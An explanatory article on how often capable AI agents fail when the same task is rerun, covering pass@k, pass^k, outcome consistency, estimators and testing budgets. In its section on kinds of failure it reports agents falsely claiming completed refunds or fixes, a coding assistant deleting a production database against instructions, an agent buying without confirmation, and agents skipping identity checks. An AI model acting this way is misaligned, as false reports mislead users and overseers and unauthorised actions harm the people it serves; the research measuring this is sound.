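# How often capable AI agents still fail when the same task is run again

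## What a residual failure is, and why one run cannot show it

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and change records in business systems. An agent given the same task twice, from the same starting point, may finish the job the first time and fail the second, or finish both times by different routes. The residual failure rate is the share of attempts that still fail, or cause harm, when the agent is already strong enough to succeed on much of what people give it. A residual failure occurs on a task the agent has shown it can do, rather than on one beyond its abilities.

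### One refund, from request to verdict

A customer asks an online shop to refund one item of an order. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Thinkingbox from tasks like this. In its retail tasks, the agent can call 33 tools, 17 that read records and 16 that change them. It must follow 945 words of company policy and talk to a simulated customer who withholds some facts until asked. To handle the refund properly, the agent must find the right order and item, check that the item is eligible, get any missing confirmation, and then change that one record and nothing else.

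The language model works within a scaffold (some researchers call it a harness), the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, a test score measures the model and the scaffold together. Changing the scaffold therefore changes the agent being tested.

A run is one complete attempt at the refund, and its trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in it. Before each run, the Thinkingbox software resets the company's records to the same starting state and opens a separate session, so that a refund from one run does not carry over to the next. Without the reset, the customer would already have her money when the second run began, so the second run would be a different task and the two results would not be comparable.

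A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded. For the refund, Li and colleagues use a program that examines the final records, regardless of the steps the agent took. It checks that the order is in the right state, the refund exists, and no other customer or item has changed. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the program multiplies the results, so a single zero fails the run.

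Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked the run as a failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark, because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

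Run the refund again and the verdict may change. Rabanser and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an airline agent that gets the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. Behind those five results lies a probability, which Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define for a fixed agent and a fixed grader. Let y be the trajectory of a run on task x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the grader passes that run and 0 if it does not. The per-task success probability is

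θ(x) = E[r(x, y)],

the average verdict over all the trajectories that the agent might produce on that task. Each run is then a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The coin stays the same from toss to toss and only the result varies. If approval was the right answer, three approvals in five give an estimate of 0.6 for θ, though with so few tosses the true value could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.8. Another agent will have another θ on the same refund.

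### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose agent A always succeeds on 90% of tasks (θ = 1) and always fails on the rest (θ = 0), while agent B succeeds 90% of the time on every task (θ = 0.9). A benchmark that runs each task once and averages the results will score both agents at 90%, though chance may move B's score by a few points.

If we pick a task at random and run it ten times, A has a 90% chance of succeeding every time, because it always completes 90% of the tasks. B has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, so its chance of succeeding all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

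Adding more tasks would not help a tester tell the two agents apart if each task is run only once. A single run of either agent on a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability 0.9, so over ten thousand tasks both would show about nine passes for every failure. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the single-run success rate is the mean of θ over the tasks, and that very different spreads of θ can have the same mean. In their example, three quarters of the tasks have θ = 0.2 and one quarter have θ = 0.8, so the mean is 0.35 even though the agent does not have that chance of success on any task.

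A second run distinguishes A from B. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, A fails the same ten tasks in both runs, while B fails about ten in each run but, on average, only one task in both.

This difference matters to a company deploying the agent. A few repeat runs reveal which tasks A cannot do. If those tasks have something in common, such as refunds on orders paid for with two cards, the company can send all such requests to staff and leave the agent the rest, where it does not fail. The company can't do this with B, because B fails one time in ten on every kind of request. If the company removes the tasks that B failed last week, B will still fail one time in ten on the tasks that remain. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast between a model that fails on "a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks" and a model that fails on a different subset each run. They argue that only the first kind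 allows targeted debugging and safe use behind guardrails.

This depends on A's bad tasks being identifiable. If they share no visible feature, the company can find them only by running them, and future customers will bring tasks that nobody has run. B also has the advantage that a second try usually works. One retry lifts its success rate from 90% to 99%, provided that a dependable check catches the first failure and nothing irreversible has happened. Retrying doesn't help A with its bad tasks, though the tasks themselves may be at fault. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task.

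Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks had at least one pass in five repeats, but only 12 of them passed all five times. A single run could have marked any of the other 12 as solved, even though the agent also failed them. Scores for a whole benchmark also vary between runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose the root causes of faults, reports scores of 62%, 69% and 76% for three passes of the Codex agent over the same cases. A rival agent on the same model scored between 66% and 71%. Depending on which passes a researcher compared, Codex could have looked anywhere from ten points better than its rival to nine points worse. Both agents used the weaker of the study's two models, so the spread is probably not typical of the best systems, but a reader who sees only one pass can't tell how wide it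 is. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), on clinical agents, also concludes that one run can show whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent.

### What "failure" covers

So far a failure has meant a zero from the grader. That lumps together outcomes that a company would treat quite differently.

Sometimes the agent does not finish the task. It cannot find the order, or it looks up everything it needs but never issues the refund. It then tells the customer or transfers her to a person, so she knows she has no refund.

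Sometimes an agent fails a task but reports success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to her card, but the database shows no refund. Advani examined 9,876 runs on the successor to τ-bench by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. The agent's last message claimed a completed action in 616 of the failures, admitted failure or handed the customer over in 753, and was ambiguous in 361. Advani sorted the messages by word patterns, which agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200, so these counts are roughly right. False success made up about 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, compared with 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result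 independently. That check may explain the difference, although Advani cautions that one such setting cannot establish the cause.

An agent can also change the wrong record and report success, as Li and colleagues found in Thinkingbox. The problem is not confined to customer service. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers with logs of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. That is not a failure rate, since a report can misdescribe work that succeeded. But when Yang and colleagues separately collected claims that agents had withdrawn when challenged, overstated success was by far the most common type. In one case, an agent told a developer that its fix would ensure the database tables existed. Its code discarded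 every statement that was supposed to create them, and the developer found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

Sometimes the agent also causes damage during the task. Rabanser and colleagues cite two well-known incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They also describe two hypothetical file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks. When they fail, one occasionally misnames a folder and the other permanently deletes shared documents. Anyone choosing between them would prefer the first, even though their success rates are the same.

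An agent can cause damage, or risk it, even in a run that the grader passes, because such a run can include a violation, which is an action that breaks a stated constraint or exceeds the agent's authorisation. In another example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results, but the agent would have done the same for a thief who guessed the reference. A grader that checks only the final records cannot catch the violation, because the records are the same whether or not the agent checks the caller's identity. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund task therefore also checks the agent's tool calls, and requires an identity check, a refund within a set limit and a confirmation to the customer.

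Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such runs corrupt successes and found that they made up between 27% and 78% of three models' τ-bench successes. These figures call for some caution because the definition covers more than strict violations (an unanswered question from the customer is enough). The best of the three models, GPT-5, is also no longer current, and it judged the runs, including its own. However, Cao et al. checked 131 of the cases by hand and upheld more than nine in ten. A failure rate from an outcome-only grader is therefore not an upper bound on how often an agent breaks the rules.

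### Small rates over many runs

An agent that fails in 0.1% of runs poses little risk to any one customer, but a company that uses it to process 10,000 refunds should expect about ten failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, n runs produce np failures on average, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per run | Expected failures in 10,000 runs | Chance of at least one |
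|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | practically certain |
| 1% | 100 | practically certain |
| 0.1% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% |

If an agent fails on 0.1% of runs, a tester who runs it once before release has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure. Even with 100 runs, the chance of seeing none is about 90%.

How much ten failures matter depends on what kind they are. Ten unfinished refunds irritate ten customers, but if the agent wrongly reports the refunds as complete, those customers are left waiting for money that nobody has sent. A single deleted production database could do more harm than all of these. It also matters whether someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite patchy reliability because developers review their output. An agent that fails unpredictably on one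 task in ten can be useful with that kind of review and still be unacceptable when it runs unattended.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level, but think that if agents did, it would no longer matter whether the remaining failures were predictable. The range is a judgement, not a measurement, and 99.9% looks too low, because a system with that accuracy that handles 10,000 requests a day still fails about ten times daily.

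An obvious objection is that better models will make these failures too rare to matter. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they answer that current agents are far from that limit on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Judging which position is closer to the truth requires more than a single score. We need to know how often today's agents fail when a task is repeated, why the same agent gets different results on the same task, and whether more capable agents have fewer of these failures or merely different ones.

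## Scoring repeated runs: pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

Suppose a tester has run every task in a benchmark 20 times. The simplest summary of the results is the single-run success rate, or pass@1, which is the mean of θ over the tasks. Pass@1 can't distinguish agents A and B, which both scored 90%, so researchers add two measures that depend on repetition. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over the tasks. When k is 1, they are the same number. The caret in pass^k (which its inventors read as "pass hat k") is part of the name, not an exponent. Pass@1 raised to the power k is usually much lower than pass^k.

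### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. In a 2019 paper, Kulal and colleagues had a model write k solutions to a problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this measure to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions from a description (the agent now called Codex is a much later product). The paper used 164 hand-written problems, each with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code returns the right results. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. On one of the example problems, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, which gives a 39% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

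Three years later, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the opposite measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. The paper tested customer service agents, which have to handle the same request properly every time. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded in about 61% of single runs but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding in eight runs out of eight.

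If runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − θ)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is θ^k. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless θ is 0 or 1. The table shows both values for Milletarì and Kundu's hypothetical agent, which has θ = 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and θ = 0.8 on the rest.

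| k | pass@k | pass^k | pass@1 to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 75% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 92% | 2.7% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.3% | practically zero |

A salesman could truthfully quote 99% for this agent and a critic 0.3%.

As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the agent can ever do, and pass^k approaches the share it never fails. The gap between them approaches the share of mixed tasks, which the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop computing tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. So roughly 42% of the tasks were mixed, and the agent failed all ten runs on the remaining 22%.

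Pass@k suits work where a dependable checker can pick the best attempt before any attempt has an effect. Code with good unit tests is the standard case. Chen and colleagues point out that the score assumes that an oracle with access to the tests picks the best attempt. In their experiments, a version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the unit tests chose among 100 attempts. When they instead submitted the attempt whose words had the highest average probability under the model, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about seven points over a single attempt, compared with about 40 when the tests chose.

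Pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect, such as refunds. A company's refund requests are not identical, but many are nearly alike, and pass^k estimates the chance that an agent handles k of them without a failure. The most useful value of k therefore depends on how many such requests the company gets. An agent with θ = 0.99 on a task has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^100 of 37%, and the second figure is the relevant one for a company with a hundred such requests a day.

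Tuning an agent for one measure can also make it worse on the other. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. For a small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied attempts make it more likely that at least one is right. That variety doesn't help someone who wants every refund to go through.

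### Why pass@1 does not determine pass^k

The last column of the table estimates pass^k by raising a published pass@1 to the power k. This estimate is always too low unless θ is the same on every task. For k = 2, the shortfall is the average of θ² minus the square of the average θ, which is the variance of θ across tasks and so can't be negative.

For larger k the argument needs one more step. Let m be the average θ. The curve θ^k bends upwards, so it never drops below the straight line that touches it at m:

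θ^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(θ − m).

Averaging both sides over the tasks removes the last term, because the average of θ − m is zero, so the average of θ^k is at least m^k. Since θ is at most 1, θ^k is at most θ, so pass^k can't exceed pass@1. Any value from m^k to m is possible. Pass^k equals m^k for agent B, which has the same θ on every task, and m for agent A, which either always succeeds or always fails on a given task.

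The GPT-4o result shows how widely θ can vary between tasks. If θ had been 0.61 on every retail task, the probability of eight successes out of eight would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. GPT-4o must therefore have almost never failed on a substantial group of tasks and done far worse than 61% on others, which pass@1 alone could not have revealed. Variation in θ also makes 1 − (1 − m)^k an overestimate of pass@k. For the hypothetical agent in the table, it gives 88% at k = 5, when the true figure is 75%.

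### Two ways to estimate pass^k

The formulas above use θ, which the tester does not know. What she has for each task is a count of c passes in n runs. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only passes. Suppose the agent passed 18 of 20 runs and k is 5. There are 15,504 groups of five runs, and 8,568 of them avoid both failures, so the estimate is 0.553.

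The other way is to substitute the observed success rate for θ and compute (c/n)^k, which statisticians call the plug-in estimate. Here it is 0.9⁵, or 0.590. The two estimates differ because the plug-in formula amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same pass can count several times within one group of five.

Only the first estimator is unbiased. If the tester repeated the whole 20-run experiment many times, the average of C(c, k)/C(n, k) would approach θ^k. The plug-in estimate would average higher, again because the curve bends upwards, so a lucky set of runs raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For a task with θ = 0.9 and 20 runs, the true pass^5 is 0.590 and the plug-in estimate averages 0.622. The bias grows as k approaches n. At k = 20, the true value is 0.12 and the plug-in estimate averages 0.26.

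Li and colleagues set out both formulas and chose the plug-in form for Thinkingbox, knowing that it was biased. They reasoned that the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k passes, so it would barely separate models on hard tasks. That is true, but the plug-in form hardly helps with those tasks. At k = 20, a task with 5 passes in 20 runs scores about one in a trillion. The choice mainly affects tasks that a model almost always passes, such as one with 19 passes, which scores 0.36 instead of 0.

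The effect is visible in the published results. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 128 of the 507 tasks, so the unbiased formula gives a pass^20 of 25.2%, but the Thinkingbox results list 30.6%. Claude Opus 5's published pass^20 of 47.53% exactly matches its share of tasks passed in all 20 runs, 241 of 507. The plug-in formula could produce that figure only if none of its other tasks had 15 or more passes, which is hard to believe. Li and colleagues probably used the unbiased formula for that row, and if so, their table slightly understates Opus 5 relative to its rivals.

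Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use the unbiased form, as does *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in conversation with simulated users. Two pass^k figures from identical runs can differ by several points if they use different formulas, so a reader comparing benchmarks has to check the formula as well as k.

Pass@k has the same pair of estimators. Chen and colleagues warn against plugging the observed rate into 1 − (1 − θ)^k, which gives values that are too low on average. They instead use 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which is one minus the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. They generated 200 attempts per problem, although their largest k was 100. Generating exactly k attempts, as Kulal and colleagues did, gives only one yes-or-no result per problem, which makes the score much noisier.

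### Outcome consistency

An agent's pass^k can fall because the agent has become more erratic or because it has become worse at the tasks. To measure erratic behaviour by itself, Rabanser and colleagues run each task K times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that pass. They average this over the tasks and call the result outcome consistency.

The formula comes from the variance of a coin toss, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

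1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs pass. Four passes in five runs give 0.36. The airline agent that approved the same refund three times and denied it twice scores 0.04.

Outcome consistency is easier to understand as the probability that two runs of a task agree, rescaled. That probability is θ² + (1 − θ)², and doubling it and subtracting one gives (2θ − 1)². Outcome consistency therefore equals 4 × pass^2 − 4 × pass@1 + 1. For agent B, that is 4 × 0.81 − 4 × 0.9 + 1, or 0.64.

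With few runs the score comes out too high. Consider a task with θ = 0.5, where the agent is as erratic as it can be and the score ought to be 0. Five runs can't split evenly, so the lowest score they can produce is 0.04, and now and then all five will agree by luck and score 1. The expected score follows from the rule that the average of a squared quantity is its mean squared plus its variance. The observed share p has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/K, so 2p − 1 has mean 2θ − 1 and variance 4θ(1 − θ)/K, and

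expected score = (2θ − 1)² + 4θ(1 − θ)/K.

At θ = 0.5 and K = 5 this is 0 + 1/5, or 0.2. Since 4θ(1 − θ) is 1 minus the true score, the expected score with five runs is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true score. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs for every agent, and they state that their formula uses the biased form of the variance. Apart from chance, this bias should not change their ranking of agents. But it shrinks the gaps between agents by a fifth, and it means their scores aren't directly comparable with those of a study that used ten runs. Multiplying the score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1 corrects the bias. Their consistency figures are best quoted from the published version, because other researchers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier preprint.

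A more serious limitation is that the score treats success and failure alike. An agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect 1. If an agent improves from θ = 0.1 to θ = 0.5 on every task, its outcome consistency drops from 0.64 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues intended this because they wanted measures that do not depend on accuracy, but the score means little without pass@1 beside it.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, tries to separate consistency from ability in another way, by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. Agent A scores 1 on this ratio and agent B scores 0.81. An agent that always fails gets no score, since the ratio is then zero divided by zero. But the lowest possible score still rises with ability, because pass^3 is at least the cube of pass@1 and the ratio is therefore at least the square of pass@1. An agent with a pass@1 of 90% can't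 score below 0.81, however erratic it is. For an agent with a pass@1 of 50%, the minimum is 0.25.

### Consistency of paths and costs

Two runs can have the same outcome but take different actions, so Rabanser and colleagues also measure trajectory consistency, in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. The second compares the order of the actions, using the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. In both cases, they average over all pairs of runs and subtract the average from 1.

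Suppose an agent handling the refund looks up the order, reads the policy, asks the customer and issues the refund in one run, but reads the policy before looking up the order in another. Each action occurs equally often in both runs, so they score 1 on the first version. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four steps, so they score 0.5 on the second. Real agents also vary less in which actions they take than in the order they take them.

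Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time or number of calls varies between runs. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and take the exponential of the negative average. If the standard deviation is half the mean for every resource, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

A customer who gets her refund does not care in what order the agent looked things up, but an auditor or whoever pays the bill might. Rabanser and colleagues accept that trajectory consistency can be undesirable in open-ended creative work, and suggest that users leave it out there. Because its importance depends on the use, their combined consistency score, which weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally, is less useful than the three separate scores.

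### What counts as a repeat

All these formulas assume that the runs on a task are independent and have the same chance of success, so the tester must reset the environment before each run, as Thinkingbox does. Nothing else may carry over between runs, and Li and colleagues also rule out sharing cached results from earlier tool calls. Leftover state can even raise a score. For example, if a refund from one run is still in place, the next run may pass without the agent doing anything.

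The most direct safeguard is to run each task on a separate machine. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked agents to reproduce the results of published papers by running the papers' code, and gave each task its own virtual machine. This kept the agents away from the benchmark's own code. It also let hundreds of tasks run at once, cutting an evaluation from over 20 days to a few hours, a saving that matters when every task is run 20 times.

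The task must also have the same right answer each time. Yao and colleagues noticed that if a simulated customer's instructions do not mention a preferred payment method, the customer may choose differently from run to run, and the final records will then differ even if the agent makes no mistakes. They rewrote the instructions until they could find no such gaps, ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, and checked every task with a success rate at or near zero.

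The tester must also decide and report what may vary between runs, because θ depends on it. In τ-bench, the customer's instructions and the database's behaviour stay fixed, while the customer's and the agent's wording varies. Thinkingbox repeats the customer's opening request word for word, but another language model writes new versions of the customer's later replies in each run. Li and colleagues therefore describe their results as robustness to a range of conversations rather than repetition of one fixed dialogue.

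Rabanser and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. Users cannot change the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so those models ran at their default settings. The study therefore did not compare the two kinds of model under quite the same conditions. The researchers warn that zero temperature may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures where some of them are most accurate.

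Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how much such a choice can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass^3 of 61% when the desktop was the same in all three runs, and 56% when two of the runs had cosmetic changes to the desktop that did not affect the task. An office where every desktop looks different should expect a result closer to 56%.

Scoring also needs a rule for breakdowns outside the agent. Li and colleagues count a run as failed if the connection to the model breaks or the testing software crashes. A company might want the same rule, since the customer doesn't get her refund either way, but the rule lowers the agent's score for faults in the system that runs it.

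## How many runs it takes to know a failure rate

A score from repeated runs is still an estimate, and it can be off for two unrelated reasons. The agent may have been lucky or unlucky in those runs, and the benchmark's tasks may be easier or harder for it than the work it will do later. Running the same tasks more times reduces the error from luck but not the error from the choice of tasks.

### Differences between tasks and differences between runs

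Suppose a benchmark has M tasks and the tester runs each of them N times. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do, the variance of its average score is

(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of θ across tasks and w is the average of θ(1 − θ). Milletarì and Kundu derive this from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a quantity into a part between groups and a part within them. Here each task is a group. A single run of a task has variance θ(1 − θ), and averaging N runs divides that by N. Differences between tasks contribute τ², which N does not affect. Averaging over M tasks then divides both parts by M. The square root of the result is the standard error, and the score usually lands within two standard errors of the true value.

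Agents A and B, which both score 90%, are the two extremes. A either always succeeds or always fails on a given task, so w is 0 and τ² is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With 100 tasks, its standard error is 3 points whether the tester runs each task once or a thousand times. B has the same θ on every task, so τ² is 0 and w is 0.09. Its standard error falls from 3 points with one run per task to 0.7 points with 20. The two agents have the same error at N = 1 because τ² + w always equals m(1 − m), where m is the average θ. One run per task is therefore enough to estimate the total error, but not to separate τ² from w.

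Whether τ² matters depends on the question. A developer checking whether yesterday's change broke any of 100 regression tests cares only about those tests, so τ² drops out and the standard error is √(w/MN), which she can make as small as she likes by adding runs. A company estimating how often the agent will fail next month's customers has to include τ², because those customers will bring different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu warn that extra runs also can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks, and the formula does not account for that error.

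### Rerunning recorded passes

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* provides real values for the two variances. The researchers took 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in which scripts check the agent's output against an expert's and place the score in a pass, partial or fail band. They recorded one run per task for each of five agents, as is usual for a leaderboard, then ran 50 of the tasks five more times with every agent under the same settings. Unlike the Thinkingbox team, they excluded runs that broke down for outside reasons, such as exhausted credit.

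Of the agents' 84 recorded passes on those 50 tasks, 24 (29%) did not hold up in all five reruns. For 20 of these, the reruns landed in more than one band. For the other four, the reruns agreed with one another but not with the recorded pass. In one of those four cases, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a recorded score of 1.0 and then scored 0 in all five reruns. Random grading was not the cause, because the scripts always returned the same verdict when the researchers ran them five times on one saved output.

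In public leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, 68 of 180 recorded passes (38%) changed band, including 21 of the 43 by Claude Fable 5.1. The recorded run was the first of the five, so this figure is based on only four fresh runs per task.

A recorded score can be a fair estimate for a whole benchmark but a poor guide to any single task, so these results do not mean that leaderboard averages are too high. If we rerun only the tasks an agent passed, some will fail because the original passes included lucky runs. Some failed tasks will likewise pass when rerun, because the agent was unlucky the first time. Over all tasks on Agents' Last Exam, no agent's average score moved by more than about 0.03.

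Five reruns also miss a lot of inconsistency. An agent with θ = 0.9 on a task passes all five reruns 59% of the time, so the share of passes that fail to reproduce would rise with more reruns. That share also varies between rounds of reruns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 22 of 87 tasks in one round. Another round reran 50 of those tasks, and it changed band on 23 of them, compared with the 13 or so that the first round would predict. The researchers report both rounds and treat the difference as sampling noise, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap. A change in how the provider served the model could also explain it.

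In the 87-task round, the variance in Sonnet's scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. By that measure, about 22% of the variation in its recorded scores came from which run happened to be saved. This noise was concentrated in a few tasks. The standard deviation across repeats was 0.007 on the median task but 0.35 on the tasks that changed band.

### More runs or more tasks

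We can put Sonnet's two variances into the formula to compare ways of spending a testing budget. (The benchmark gives partial credit, so 0.040 takes the place of the average of θ(1 − θ), but the formula is otherwise the same.)

| Plan | Total runs | Standard error for new tasks | Standard error for the tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 tasks, 1 run each | 87 | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 87 tasks, 5 runs each | 435 | 4.2 points | 1.0 point |
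| 87 tasks, 20 runs each | 1,740 | 4.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 435 tasks, 1 run each | 435 | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |

Going from one run per task to 20 multiplies the bill by 20 but barely improves the estimate for new tasks. Spending a quarter of that on new tasks halves the error. With a fixed total of R runs, the variance is τ²/M + w/R, and only the first term depends on how the tester divides the runs. So for estimating an average success rate, a new task that costs nothing to write is always worth more than a repeat, for any agent whose θ varies between tasks.

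But tasks do cost something to write and check, and single runs can't measure consistency. Pass^k and outcome consistency need repeats, and they need more of them than pass@1 does. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate for one task:

Σ [C(k, r) · C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k)] · (θ^(2k−r) − θ^(2k)),

summed over r from 1 to k. The square bracket is the chance that two of the groups of k runs behind the estimate have exactly r runs in common, and the rest is the covariance that this overlap creates.

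If a task's true success rate θ is 0.9, the rate observed over 20 runs has a standard error of 0.07. The pass^5 estimate from those runs has a standard error of 0.23, and its true value is 0.59, so it is close to useless for a single task. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the standard error to about 0.02. A published pass^k can therefore be accurate for a benchmark but give little information about which tasks are dependable.

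### Why intervals must resample whole tasks

A common mistake is to treat repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence of how the agent will do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks, each with its own θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Running each task 20 times gives 400 results with an average of 48%. The correct standard error for new tasks is 7.3 percentage points, but treating the results as 400 independent tasks gives 2.5. More runs of the same 20 tasks would shrink the incorrect figure towards zero, even though the tester would have seen no new tasks.

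The usual way to avoid this without a formula is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. The tester draws 20 tasks at random from her 20, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each task together. She computes the score, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the scores. If she drew individual runs instead, nearly every sample would contain all 20 tasks, so the range would hardly reflect how much the score depends on which tasks she chose. Where tasks come in families, such as several bugs from one code library, she should draw whole families. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point by applying their formula with business settings, such as retail or banking, as the units in place of tasks.

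Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, had an average success rate of 47.9% on 104 Thinkingbox banking tasks. A version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, averaged 62.4%. The standard errors of these two rates are 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the published standard error of the gap between them is only 1.2 points. Comparing models on the same tasks cancels some of the variation between tasks. But run-to-run noise alone would produce a standard error of almost exactly 1.2 points over 20 runs per task, so the published figure seems to reflect uncertainty about the gap on those 104 tasks, not on banking requests in general.

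Success rates rose on 69 of the 104 tasks and fell on 28, but the 95% interval excluded zero for only 46 of these changes. After 20 runs of each task, a tester would have trouble identifying which ones the training had made worse.

In all five business settings, the extra training clearly raised pass@1 and also raised the estimates of pass^k, but it hardly changed pass@20. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do, and did little to expand the range of tasks it could do. As they say, the statistics behind their framework are mostly textbook material. The framework's main use is to make testers state which error they are reporting.

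### What a clean record proves

If an agent passes all 20 runs of a task, its observed failure rate is zero, and so is the standard error computed from that rate. Obviously this doesn't prove that the agent never fails. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate p could be before 20 clean runs became implausible. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

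1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 20.

| Clean runs of one task | 95% upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, which corresponds to the last two rows. A single failure raises the number of runs needed, for example from 300 to about 470 to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

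The bound applies to one task run many times, or to the average failure rate over all tasks if the tester draws a fresh task for every run. It does not apply to a mixture of the two, such as 15 tasks run 20 times each. Suppose a tester sees no failures in those 300 runs. If the agent is like A and always fails on one task in ten, there is a 21% chance that the 15 tasks include none that it always fails. Because repeat runs of a task might always end the same way, the safe bound for new tasks comes from n = 15 and is 18%, rather than the 1% that n = 300 would give.

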